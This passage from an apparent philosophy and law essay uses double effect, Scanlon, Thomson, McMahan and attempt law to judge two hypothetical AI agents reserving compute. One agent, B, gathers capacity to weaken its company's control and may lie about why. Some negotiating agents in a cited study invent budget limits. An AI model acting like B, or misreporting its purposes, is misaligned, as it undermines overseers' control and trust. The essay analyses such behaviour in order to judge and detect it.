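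Asking first is milder still. The encyclopedia notes that international humanitarian law requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and that philosophers' stories about the tactical bomber never mention this duty. An agent can usually warn its overseers with a single message. Neither agent in the original example did so, which counts against A as well as B. If the staff were available and the deadline was weeks away, A could easily have avoided the harm it caused. The harm was still a side effect, but A did not do what the doctrine requires of someone who causes one.

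If A takes the minimization requirement seriously, it will make the same reservation as B only when no milder option exists, for example when the provider sells only one kind of reservation, the staff are asleep and the traffic is already rising. The doctrine still distinguishes the two agents in that case, although overseers could not tell them apart from their logs. When a milder option does exist, overseers can learn a lot from whether the agent took it. But passing it up does not prove that the agent is like B, because an agent that cares only about the deadline would also pass it up for the cheaper reservation.

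### How narrowly an aim can be drawn

Bennett also raised what philosophers call the problem of closeness. The terror bomber does not strictly need anyone to die, since the plan would work just as well if the civilians only seemed dead until the enemy surrendered and then came back to life. One could therefore argue that their deaths are a side effect. Philippa Foot showed how absurd this reasoning can become with the example of cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the cave's mouth. If they used dynamite to clear the way, they could hardly excuse themselves by saying that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if agents may describe their aims this narrowly, the doctrine will rule out almost nothing, because hardly any plan strictly requires that someone be harmed.

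The same argument applies to B. It needs the staff not to take the machines back, but it would do just as well if they could and never did. It is therefore unclear why we should say that B aims to weaken their control.

The formal test gives a partial answer. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. Whether the terror bomber can intend the civilians' deaths under this test depends on how one draws the causal model. The deaths lie on the path from the bombs to the surrender if they cause the civilians to look dead, but not if the deaths and the appearance of death are separate results of the explosion. B is easier to classify because the day's delay itself would stop the staff from recovering the machines in time.

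That answer fails if B is sure that nobody will want the machines back. The delay then does nothing for B, so it counts as a side effect under the test, even though B is still keeping the company's machines for its own purposes. The reply that keeping them just *is* taking control away from the company relies on the idea Foot raised, that whatever is close enough to an agent's aim counts as part of it, and no one has managed to say how close is close enough. McMahan adds that a loose standard would undermine Aquinas's own example. If the only way to stop an attacker is with a flame-thrower, killing the attacker is about as close to stopping them as killing the civilians is to making them seem dead.

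Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, suggests dropping closeness and relying on people's ordinary, shared understanding of what counts as a given action. This works well for the cavers, since everyone understands that blowing a man to pieces is killing him. It is less useful for AI agents, because people have had little time to agree on when holding spare capacity counts as taking control.

Moschella accepts the narrow reading of intention and explains the wrong by unfairness instead. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to protect others intends to absorb the blast, not to die. By the same reasoning, someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley does not strictly intend his death, but it is unfair to force him into that role. One could likewise object that B treats the company unfairly when it uses the machines for purposes the company has not agreed to. That objection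 may well be right, but it relies on a norm of fairness rather than on double effect. The encyclopedia reports a similar general criticism, that once someone spells out the principles that make a harm acceptable, those principles provide the whole justification and double effect adds nothing.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) tried to save the doctrine of double effect by recasting it as a distinction between direct and indirect agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something to serve its purpose, and they are harmed as a result. The agent need not intend the harm itself. In indirect agency, the agent either does not intend to involve the victims in this way or intends an involvement that does not contribute to their harm. Direct agency requires a stronger justification because it carries an offensive presumption that the victims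 are available for the agent's purposes. Terror bombing is direct because the bomber intends the explosion to strike the civilians, even if the bomber needs them only to seem dead.

This version would cover B even when B expects no interference, because B deliberately uses the company's property and the company loses control as a result. But it would also cover A, which deliberately takes hold of the company's machines with the same result. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) shows that Quinn's category is too broad in this way. In one example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in a library, so he lies about some music at a coffeehouse to get Sam to leave. Jack foresees that one of the drunk drivers racing in the area will kill Sam. Jack acts callously, but Sam's death is a typical side effect, and it still counts as direct agency because Jack involved Sam in his plan.

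Quinn limits the principle to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent's intention. This limit cannot distinguish A from B, because the reservation is the same act in both cases and violates the company's rights in both or in neither. McMahan makes a similar objection with two cases in which someone asks a wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and roll up the car windows. The risk of a lightning strike is one in a million, but in both cases lightning kills him. In the first, the person only wants the windows closed, while in the second, the person hopes for lightning in order to inherit the uncle's fortune. The request violates no right in either case, but to McMahan the intention seems to transform the morality of the second.

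### When disapproval comes first

The doctrine requires people to decide what an agent intended before they decide whether it acted permissibly. Joshua Knobe's research suggests that they often work in the opposite order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. If this saves five other workers, many people would call the death a side effect. If it saves a rare wildflower, they may say that the person meant the worker to die, although the death plays the same part in both plans.

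Engineers who already distrust an agent might make the same mistake when it reserves machines and delays other work. They might say that the agent was trying to tie up the machines, but call the same delay an unfortunate side effect if a trusted agent caused it. The supposed difference in intention would then come from their verdict, so it could not support that verdict.

Quinn claimed that the direct-agency version avoids arguments about whether an agent harmed someone intentionally, because it relies only on what the agent uncontroversially intended. Fischer and colleagues doubt this, since Jack's case seems to depend on whether he brought about Sam's death intentionally. The behavioral test is a better safeguard. Before running it, people who disagree about the agent can write down what they expect the agent to do if the move already has spare machines. They still have to agree on a causal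 model, but no one's disapproval can change the result. Knobe's finding is a good reason not to rely on how people label an agent's conduct, but it does not show that B has no plan.

### Cases that differ only in intent

Uwe Steinhoff thinks the doctrine would have little appeal if its defenders chose their examples fairly. *The Secret to the Success of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Steinhoff 2018) argues that the usual pairs of examples differ in more than intention, and that the contrast disappears once everything else is equal. In both cases of a matched pair that Moschella discusses, a private person with a just cause throws a grenade in front of a pedestrian. One thrower intends the pedestrian to die, while the other only foresees the death. Steinhoff finds the two throws equally justifiable or unjustifiable.

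A companion article, Steinhoff's *Wild Goose Chase* (2018), disputes Quinn's claim about attitudes. Suppose a villain will kill ten children unless you slap the innocent man beside you. In a variant, the villain demands only a slapping movement, and the man's face happens to be in the way. You use the man as a means in the first case but not in the second. Steinhoff argues that in both cases you can slap him without thinking that he exists for your purposes, and you can regret the slap and apologize for it.

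Moschella replies that the grenade cases leave out too much. Readers don't know what the just cause is, or why the thrower cannot warn the pedestrian and wait. If both throws are wrong because they are disproportionate, a difference in intention will be hard to notice. The slapping cases have the opposite problem, because one slap is so minor compared with ten lives that both acts are permissible on any version of the doctrine that is not absolute. These cases count against Quinn's explanation of the doctrine more than against the doctrine itself.

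Moschella offers a different matched pair. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one, a local politician whose policies you think are harmful. In one version you divert it only to save the five. In the other you also intend the politician's death, to end those policies. Moschella judges the first act right and the second wrong, and argues that only in the first could you honestly tell the politician's widower that politics had nothing to do with it. McMahan's two cases about the uncle are matched at least as closely, since the request and the risk are the same. Both pairs draw a strong reaction, though critics such as Scanlon would say it is a reaction to the person rather than the act.

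The politician resembles an agent with mixed aims, which may be more common than a pure A or B. Suppose an agent reserves capacity to protect the move but would also welcome the extra control. By the formal test, control is one of the things it intends if it would still reserve the capacity when the move already had spare machines. Otherwise, the extra control is a welcome side effect.

A case in which A and B differ only in intent needs stricter conditions than Moschella's. There must be no milder option and no one to ask. The reservation must expire on its own, and the company must retire both agents that night, so that B never gets to use the machines. The benefit to the move, the day's delay and the later risk are then the same for both agents. A defender of the doctrine can still say that B's reservation was impermissible and A's was not. But canceling either reservation would expose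 the move to the same outage, and the company would have the same reason to let both stand.

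## Judging the act and judging the agent

One reason to let both reservations stand is that both are permissible, and any fault is in agent B rather than in its reservation. Mill separated the morality of an act from the worth of the agent in this way, but one need not be a utilitarian to do so. The philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon both reject the view that only consequences matter, and deny that an agent's intention generally determines whether its act is permissible.

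### The pilot who asks for advice

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) imagines a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. The pilot asks whether he may do it. According to double effect, the answer would depend on whether he would be aiming at the factory or the hospital. Thomson finds it hard to believe that anyone should settle the question by "looking inward" for an intention. She thinks the pilot should consider what the bombs would destroy, whom they would kill and what is at stake in the war.

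Thomson's other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he takes to be poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is surely permissible for him to give it to her, because she needs it to live. His plan to kill her puts him gravely at fault without making the act wrong. Someone can also act wrongly without being at fault, if they have a complete excuse. Thomson concludes that fault has no bearing on whether an act is permissible. Intention has no bearing either, because in Thomson's view it matters only by putting the agent at fault.

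An agent deciding whether to reserve machines can ask whether the move may need them, what they cost, who else wants them and what the company's rules allow. Its own motive doesn't affect the answers. If the answers favor the reservation, then on Thomson's view A and B are both permitted to make it.

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, replies that people who think intention matters have never expected anyone to decide what is permissible by inspecting their own intentions. A conscientious person usually has no settled intention until they have worked out what is permissible. The terror bomber, however, already plans to spread terror, and he can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason. Both sides agree that spreading terror cannot justify killing children. McMahan infers that the bomber may not act for that reason, even if he could permissibly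 drop the same bombs for another.

McMahan also points out that Alfred is wrong about what he bought, so he is a poor test of whether intention matters. A devoted husband who reasonably believed that the cure was poison would raise the same puzzle. Giving it to his wife would be permissible in light of the facts, but not in light of his beliefs. McMahan accepts both senses of "permissible", along with a third that depends on the available evidence. These senses help with the agent that misread the migration plan, whose huge reservation was reasonable given its beliefs but not given the facts. They do not distinguish A from B if both have the same accurate information about the move.

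Thomson's argument is strongest when the person asking is the one who will act. The pilot does not need to predict what he will do after the raid, because that is up to him. But an overseer who receives B's request for machines needs to predict what B will do with them, so it is reasonable for the overseer to ask what B wants them for.

### Deciding and criticizing a decision

In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon explains the appeal of double effect by distinguishing two uses of a moral principle, which he thinks double effect confuses. People use principles prospectively, to decide what to do, and retrospectively, to appraise how someone decided. Scanlon's later book *Moral Dimensions* (2008) calls these the deliberative and critical uses. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) gives Scanlon's example of a broken promise. Breaking a promise is normally wrong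 because the person made the promise. If they break it for selfish reasons, their decision is open to further criticism, but the selfishness does not explain why the act was wrong.

The book then separates permissibility, meaning and blame. Permissibility depends on Scanlon's general theory of wrongness. *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, in the London Review of Books, summarizes the theory as holding that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement would rule it out. An act's meaning is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons they had. To blame someone is to judge that their reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others, and to change one's attitude toward them accordingly.

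Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which judgments of the act and the agent differ. Someone calls their ailing grandfather only to stop their mother from nagging them. The call is permissible, and not calling would hardly be an improvement. But the caller lacks concern for the grandfather, so they should make the same call with a better attitude.

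On this account, both reservations are permissible if company policy allows them, but they differ in meaning because B's shows that it will use an assignment to collect resources for itself. The company would have reason to treat B differently even if B could not have wanted anything else. Lillehammer notes that Scanlon's account of blame does not depend on any theory of free will. A person can, for example, end a friendship over a friend's deceit without first establishing that the friend could have acted otherwise.

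Scanlon does allow intention to affect permissibility indirectly. An intention can make further harm more likely, which he calls its predictive significance. It can also matter when people deal with someone only because they assume that person is acting for certain reasons. For instance, a wealthy relative may be generous to a likely heir because the heir seems to care about the relative's health. If the heir cares only about the will, accepting the generosity is wrong, because people may not take advantage of others' mistaken beliefs about their intentions.

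B may be doing something similar. Suppose the company lets agents reserve machines without asking permission only because it assumes they want them for the assigned job. Then B exploits a mistaken assumption and A does not, so Scanlon could say that B's reservation is impermissible and A's is not, even though their logs are identical. But if the company gave every agent a fixed quota to use for any purpose, B would not be exploiting a mistake.

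### Whether other principles can do the work of intention

Anyone who gives up double effect still has to explain what is wrong with terror bombing. Scanlon answers with a principle that permits deadly force in war only if it can be expected to bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and only if the harm to civilians is as small as possible and proportionate to that advantage. Killing civilians to undermine public morale does not count as a military advantage, so the principle forbids terror bombing whatever the bomber intends. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, finds this exclusion ad hoc, since commanders have often bombed civilians because they expected a military advantage.

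McMahan tests Scanlon's principle with a third bomber. The enemy government holds regular referendums on its unjust war and surrenders automatically if support falls below a certain level. The bomber kills enough of the war's supporters to trigger the surrender. His plan does not involve terror, and the deaths lead directly to victory. McMahan argues that if a neutral step such as destroying a factory can justify civilian deaths, it is hard to see why removing that step would make the killing wrong. Yet most people would condemn this bomber's killing, and the obvious explanation is that he intends the deaths.

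This is a serious problem for Scanlon, but it may matter less for a company's rules about AI agents. McMahan supports his view by arguing that a single principle about intention explains many firm moral beliefs, including beliefs about war and terrorism. He concedes that he might not have thought to include intention if he were designing morality from scratch. A company writing rules for reserving machines is much closer to starting from scratch, because few people have firm beliefs about spare computing capacity that the rules would need to preserve.

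The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen uses the cases of two more pilots to challenge Scanlon's claim that double effect confuses two questions (Wołk 2025, *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*). An altruistic terror bomber kills civilians to end the war with as few civilian deaths in total as possible. She would also make money from the raid, but she treats this as irrelevant. A selfish tactical bomber destroys an ammunition factory purely for the money and cares nothing about the civilians nearby.

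The selfish pilot's deliberation is worse in an important respect, because she ignores everyone's life but her own. If defenders of double effect were only criticizing how people decide, they should object more to her raid, but they say the altruistic pilot's raid is the impermissible one. So they do not seem to be confusing the two questions. Wołk, defending Scanlon, argues that the altruistic pilot deliberates badly too, since she acts for a reason that cannot justify what she does. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why defenders of double effect are more lenient about the selfish pilot's raid. Lippert-Rasmussen's cases weaken Scanlon's account of why people find the doctrine attractive. They count less against the claim that permissibility does not depend on intention, which could be true even if Scanlon has misdiagnosed his opponents.

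### Whether anyone can choose their reasons

Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to alternatives that an agent can choose between, and that agents cannot choose what to see as a reason. He imagines a politician who hates a man in mortal danger and saves him only because her political rival would inherit his fortune. If she cannot make herself care about him, she can either save him for this reason or not save him. Since saving him is obviously permissible, Scanlon concludes that she may do so for a bad reason.

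McMahan answers that her reason is unattractive but not wrongful. Double effect does not require people to act for the best reasons. Someone who refrains from stealing only because they fear prison does nothing wrong. McMahan then describes a person who could easily save a stranger but would gain nothing by it. The only reason to help is the stranger's need, and this person is indifferent to it. If people cannot choose to see the force of a reason, and permissibility covers only what they can choose, then letting the stranger die would not be wrong. McMahan thinks we should reject that conclusion and condemn the person for not thinking harder about what they owed the stranger.

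B's reason is worse than the politician's because B wants control that the company has not agreed to give it. So the appeal to choice is not enough to show that B's reservation is permissible.

Lillehammer raises a different difficulty with the example of someone who tells your friends a true but embarrassing story about you, purely to humiliate you. He argues that the intention is part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and that nothing more basic is needed to explain why it is wrong. Deception is similar. If B tells the company that it wants the machines only for the move, it is lying, even though A could truthfully say the same thing. But one can fully describe the act of reserving machines without mentioning a motive. Lillehammer's argument therefore applies more clearly to what B says about the reservation than to the reservation itself.

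### What some agent could intend

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, believes that Thomson misunderstands how intention enters into double effect. He relies on the distinction between types and tokens. Bombing this factory now is a type of act that any of several pilots could perform, while one pilot's actual raid is a token of it. On a version of the doctrine that concerns types, an act is permissible if some agent could do it for a sufficiently good end without intending the harm. The pilot who asks for advice can then get an answer without examining his own intentions, because the act's permissibility doesn't depend on them.

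This answers Thomson's objection, but it also removes the difference between A and B. Their reservations are the same type of act, and A shows that an agent can make one for a good end, so B's reservation is permissible too. The doctrine would still forbid acts that no one could do without aiming at harm, such as bombing a hospital with no military target nearby.

It is also unclear why a possible good intention should count for more than a possible bad one. One agent could reserve the machines to help with the move, and another could reserve them to gain control. If the first possibility made this type of act permissible and the second made it impermissible, it would be both. A defender can reply that an act needs only one adequate justification. But then the act is permissible because a good justification exists, whether or not the agent acts on it, which is close to what Thomson believed.

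### Whether a bad agent must act badly

Cavanaugh thinks it is a mistake to separate the two judgments so sharply. He argues that we should expect a defective agent to produce defective acts, just as a defective artist produces defective art. He draws on Aquinas's example of a man who has a duty to give to the poor but will do it only out of vanity. The man does wrong if he gives for that reason, and he neglects his duty if he does not give. Cavanaugh advises that the man should give, and holds that he would then act both permissibly and wrongly.

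Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, disagrees with Thomson about her 1999 example. A dying patient in terrible pain desperately wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also cause death. The only available doctor would inject it out of revenge. Thomson says that the doctor is a bad person but may give the injection. Cavanaugh replies that a bad dancer dances badly, and that a grave defect in an agent should likewise mean a grave defect in the act, so if the doctor is as bad as Thomson says, the injection ought to be impermissible.

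The comparison with dancing is not convincing. A bad dancer's lack of skill is visible in the dance. But B may be excellent at reserving machines, and its reservation is no worse than A's in any way the company could point to. A reservation is also more like a pot than a dance, because it exists apart from the process of making it, and a potter who works out of spite can make a good pot. Cavanaugh sets such products aside.

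Moschella offers a better reason for connecting the act with the agent. On the natural-law theory Moschella defends, people shape their character through what they choose in a way they do not through side effects they merely accept. Someone who chooses a death, even reluctantly and as a means, takes on the identity of a killer until they make a contrary choice. This would explain why choosing the delay reflects on B more than accepting it reflects on A. But Moschella presents this as a claim about the nature of choice, not an empirical finding, so an overseer cannot use it to estimate how likely B is to do something similar again.

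Cavanaugh's milder position, that an act can be both permissible and morally flawed, seems more plausible. It would let the company call B's reservation morally flawed without forbidding it. Thomson would say that the flaw is in B, not in the reservation, but this disagreement would give the company no reason to treat B or the reservation differently.

The harder position has a further problem when applied to software. Cavanaugh says the vengeful doctor is trapped because of earlier wrongdoing, which led to the desire for revenge. Aquinas denied that anyone could be in such a trap through no fault of their own. Suppose B's job requires it to renew the credential, and B can do so only out of its usual interest in gaining access. If B's motive came from its training, B did not bring the dilemma on itself. If Aquinas's view applies to software at all, B must then have some permissible option,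 and the obvious one is to renew the credential.

### Actions as signs

Markoč (2016) defends the view that intentions may indicate what kind of people we are, or whether we deserve blame, but are never in themselves a reason why an act is permitted or forbidden. David Hume had already linked acts to character in Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He held that when we praise an action, we are really praising the motive behind it, and that we treat the action as a sign of something in the person's mind and temper. On his view, the outward performance has no merit of its own. If we blame someone for failing to act, then learn that they had the right motive but a hidden obstacle stopped them, we withdraw our blame.

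Hume was writing about merit, so Thomson could accept much of this without changing her view of permissibility. An overseer can use his idea that an act can be a sign of a motive. The reservation is not a sign of motive if, as before, A and B are equally likely to make it. A false explanation for the reservation would be a better sign, because A has no need to give one.

Psychologists have found that people sometimes judge an act and a person differently. *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier, 2015) describes an experiment about two men who each discover that his girlfriend has been unfaithful. One beats up his girlfriend, and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. Participants thought that beating the woman was the worse act, but that the man who beat the cat was the worse person. They apparently took cruelty to the cat as stronger evidence of a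 bad character.

Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman (2012), in *Benefiting From Misfortune*, studied judgments of people who stand to gain from harm they do not cause, such as investors whose investments pay off if a natural disaster strikes. Participants found such people blameworthy even though investing could not cause the disaster. This seems to be because participants thought these people wanted the harm to happen.

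Neither experiment can show which judgments are correct. The first compares two different acts, whereas A and B do the same thing. The second suggests that beliefs about what a person wants can make a harmless act seem blameworthy. Scanlon could call this a confusion, while McMahan could call it an ordinary moral belief that a theory should try to preserve. Cavanaugh rightly remarks that if double effect rests on an illusion, many people share it, but people also share optical illusions, so wide agreement doesn't show that a judgment is correct.

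### Approving a step without trusting the agent

McMahan thinks intention affects permissibility, but he separates what an agent may do from what its supervisor may do. He describes a commander who has good reason to destroy a military facility beside a children's hospital and has only two pilots available. One would aim at the facility but is incompetent and would probably miss. The other is skilled but would drop the bomb to kill the children and spread terror. McMahan believes that the skilled pilot would be acting impermissibly, but that the commander may send him anyway, because the reasons for the raid justify the harm and the commander is not responsible for the pilot's private aims.

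The company can reason similarly about B's reservation if the move needs the machines. Thomson would say that the reservation is permissible, and McMahan might disagree, but neither view requires the company to cancel it.

This reasoning assumes that the supervisor has dealt with any further danger from the agent. McMahan makes the assumption explicit in another example, where one can prevent either 100 murders or 101 accidental deaths. He would prevent the accidents, but only if the murderers will afterward be confined and unable to harm anyone else. Otherwise, preventing the murders might save more lives in the long run.

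By approving the reservation, the company therefore agrees only to let B hold a certain number of machines until a certain date. It doesn't have to trust B with the next project. Likewise, the commander could send the skilled pilot to bomb this facility without letting him choose the next target.

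## How the law treats preparation that could serve either purpose

The company can cancel a reservation without deciding what agent B deserves, but a criminal court trying someone for preparing a crime has to convict or acquit. Suppose Ruth and Martin each buy several sacks of fertilizer from a garden center. Ruth wants hers for her vegetables. Martin also has a garden, but he has written in his diary that he will use his to make a bomb.

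Common-law courts have generally refused to punish people for merely intending or preparing to commit a crime, though they do punish attempts. They therefore have to decide when preparation becomes an attempt, and whether evidence like Martin's diary should affect the answer. In 1855 an English judge required an act "immediately connected" with the offence. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, a New Zealand case note, criticises that phrase for not helping anyone tell which acts qualify.

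### Conduct that reveals its own purpose

The New Zealand judge John Salmond proposed a clearer rule in a 1902 textbook and applied it in *R v Barker* (1924). Under this rule, called the equivocality test, an act is an attempt only if the act itself is evidence of the criminal purpose behind it. An act that looks innocent is not an attempt, even if a confession or diary reveals a criminal purpose.

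The New Zealand Herald (1924) reported that Barker had written to a boy and gone to meet him, and that police confronted him there. Barker admitted he had intended to commit an offence, but his lawyer argued that intention alone was not a crime. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for attempted indecent assault.

Later defendants did better under the test. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts* describes a man who climbed into someone else's car and admitted he meant to steal the battery. He was not guilty of attempted theft, because getting into a car can have an innocent explanation.

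New Zealand's parliament abolished the test in 1961, but courts continued to disagree about how to use evidence of intention. *Criminal attempts* (Briggs, 2018) describes a 1982 case in which police stopped a group of men a mile from the post office they planned to rob. The men had balaclavas and loaded air rifles, but the Court of Appeal assessed their conduct separately from their intentions and held that they were still only preparing.

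The country's highest court rejected that separation in *Justin Ames Johnston v The Queen* (2016). A father had found Johnston on the family's back lawn one evening, near the outbuilding where the teenage daughter slept. Johnston argued that he might have been there to commit burglary, which would have explained his conduct equally well. Prosecutors relied on his previous sexual assaults and his stated intention to assault a young girl. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for attempted sexual violation.

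Finn (2017), in *Johnston v R*, finds the court's reasoning persuasive, because a judge who ignores the defendant's aim cannot say which offence the conduct was leading to, and would in effect bring back the equivocality test. Briggs is more worried that, with strong enough evidence of intention, a skilled prosecutor could make almost any conduct appear guilty.

### Conduct that supports other evidence

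The American Law Institute chose a middle course in its Model Penal Code (1962), which many US states have used to revise their criminal law. Section 5.01 requires the person to have taken a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in a crime. The step must also strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. This means it has to support the other evidence of that purpose, whereas Salmond's test required it to prove the purpose by itself.

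The Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt*, a state law based on the Code with official commentary, explains the reasoning. An act that is not dangerous in itself can still show, together with the person's intention, that the person is dangerous. The court therefore considers how much the defendant has already done, not how much remains to be done. The corroboration requirement is meant to exclude ambiguous conduct. The commentary lists, as one example of what may be a substantial step, having materials that can serve no lawful purpose for the person in the circumstances. By contrast, a Hawaii appeals court held in 2005 that possessing methamphetamine was not a substantial step toward distributing it, because nothing showed that the defendant had offered or agreed to supply any.

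### Any conduct, with the forbidden intention

A third approach is to make preparation a crime in its own right. Under section 5 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2006*, a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, is guilty if they engage in "any conduct in preparation". They need not have a particular attack in mind, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, earlier law did not reach this far, because an attempt required more than preparation and a conspiracy required an agreement. Lowe, in *Preparation of Terrorist Acts Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006*, stresses the practical benefit that police can consider an arrest early enough to stop an attack.

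The three rules lead to different mistakes, as the case of a third buyer, Clare, shows. She lives in an apartment and is writing a thriller. She buys a sack of fertilizer so she can describe it accurately, and her notebook contains pages written in the voice of a bomber.

| Buyer | Equivocality test | Substantial step | Preparation offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who is growing vegetables | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
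| Martin, who plans a bomb and has a garden | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| Martin, if he had no garden and stored the sacks beside his target | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Clare, who is writing a thriller | Not guilty | Some risk of a wrongful conviction | Greater risk of a wrongful conviction |

Salmond's test fully protects Clare, but it also protects Martin, even if he confesses. The substantial-step test depends on circumstances that may have little to do with guilt. Martin can point to his garden as an innocent explanation, but Clare has no garden, so her purchase looks suspicious. Under section 5, the outcome depends on whether the court reads the diary and the notebook correctly. The prosecution must still prove Clare's intention beyond reasonable doubt, but the purchase itself doesn't have to be evidence of that intention.

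If agents A and B were people, neither of the first two rules would distinguish them. Their reservations look equally innocent, and because their circumstances are the same, B's reservation corroborates a bad purpose no more than A's does. An offence modeled on section 5 could distinguish them, but it might still not cover B, because B wants capacity for whatever it later decides to do, which may or may not include anything forbidden. Even a would-be terrorist with no particular target intends a forbidden kind of act. To cover B, the offence would have to prohibit gathering resources for open-ended purposes.

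The law also distinguishes aims from side effects differently than the doctrine of double effect does. According to the Hawaii commentary, someone who sets fire to a building can be guilty of attempted murder if they are practically certain the people inside will die, even if they see the deaths as a regrettable by-product. A legislature that applied this approach to computing capacity would treat A and B alike whenever both knew their reservations would shut down another team's service.

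### Risky agents without intentions

All of these rules assume a defendant with intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do. If liability requires intention, a company could avoid liability by giving the work to software. They propose treating AI systems as risky agents and holding the people who design, deploy and use them to objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of what anyone intended.

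Ayres and Balkin suggest that courts could presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, they would instead require the people behind an AI system to show reasonable care. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a neighbor's criminal record and it invents one. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to test the system and filter its output, as courts do with a defective product. They see no point in asking whether the chatbot knew that the record was false.

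In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the speaker understood the fear they were causing, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that this reason for examining a person's actual state of mind does not apply to today's AI programs, because they have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear.

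On this view, the company's liability for a reservation doesn't depend on whether agent A or agent B made it. If the company let the agent reserve unlimited capacity and another team's service failed as a result, the company was careless either way. The presumption about foreseeable consequences would go further and treat A as intending a shortage it did not want.

Motive can still matter indirectly, because what counts as reasonable care depends on what the company knows. If tests had shown that the agent collects credentials it does not need, a careful company would have given it less access. Ayres and Balkin can accept this, since the evidence would be used to judge the company's conduct rather than any guilt on the agent's part.

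### Whether courts can find intention in software

The premise that AI systems lack intentions is open to challenge. Ward and colleagues' formal test defines what an agent intends without assuming that it has a human mind. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take a more practical approach. They point out that courts usually infer intention from conduct and already attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They therefore argue that courts should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the law in question. They list five factors to consider: how independently the system acts, whether it persists toward a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is and where it is deployed.

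Gervais and Nay tested an agent's persistence by asking it to build a web server with a login system while they introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command and usually tried another method. In a second experiment, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licenses, and some agents invented budget limits that were not in their instructions.

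These results are good evidence that agents can pursue a goal flexibly, but much weaker evidence about why they pursue it. A and B would both keep trying if the first reservation failed, so persistence would show that each made its reservation deliberately, but not what it wanted the machines for. Two of the five factors, opacity and the place of deployment, are reasons for a court to treat conduct as intentional when proof is difficult or the stakes are high, rather than evidence of purpose. This may be sensible when deciding who pays for an accident, but it would be a poor way to find out whether an agent is like B.

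In practice, Gervais and Nay disagree with Ayres and Balkin less than it first appears. They also hold people responsible and oppose convicting AI systems, which cannot be blamed or sanctioned in a morally meaningful way. They would prosecute people who deploy AI systems recklessly, consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They also suggest offences for deploying inadequately controlled systems in high-risk settings, even if no harm follows. Like section 5, these offences would allow early intervention, but the guilty mind would be a person's.

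Both proposals need a human to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that identifies this as a weak point. For two thousand years, the law has dealt with nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations and Hindu idols, through human officeholders whom it can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable person in that role.

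*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws themselves. This could help when no responsible person is within reach, but the problem of intention returns because an agent cannot comply with a law like section 5 unless someone has specified what counts as the agent's intention.

### Punishment and prevention

Much of the law's caution about preparation comes from the harm a conviction does to a person. Suppose 10,000 people buy fertilizer and one of them is planning an attack. Investigators who read all their messages identify the plotter but also wrongly suspect one in every thousand innocent buyers. That leaves about 11 suspects, 10 of them innocent. It would be reasonable to investigate all 11 further, but unjust to imprison them.

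Briggs illustrates the same point with *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the White Queen has a messenger in prison before his trial and his crime. Alice agrees that it would be better if he never committed the crime, but not that it would be better to punish him. Briggs suggests that a separate offence of preparation, with lower penalties than for an attempt, might let police step in early without calling every early step an attempt. Such an offence could also encourage legislatures to criminalize conduct at ever earlier stages.

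Punishment requires fault because it condemns someone for what they have done, but a preventive measure may require only a risk large enough to justify it. If the company wrongly cancels A's reservation, it loses an expected benefit of about $3,000 and nobody goes to prison. The company can therefore act on evidence far too weak for a conviction, without waiting for conduct that reveals a bad purpose. The presumption of innocence doesn't obviously apply to a decision about whether an agent may hold a credential overnight.

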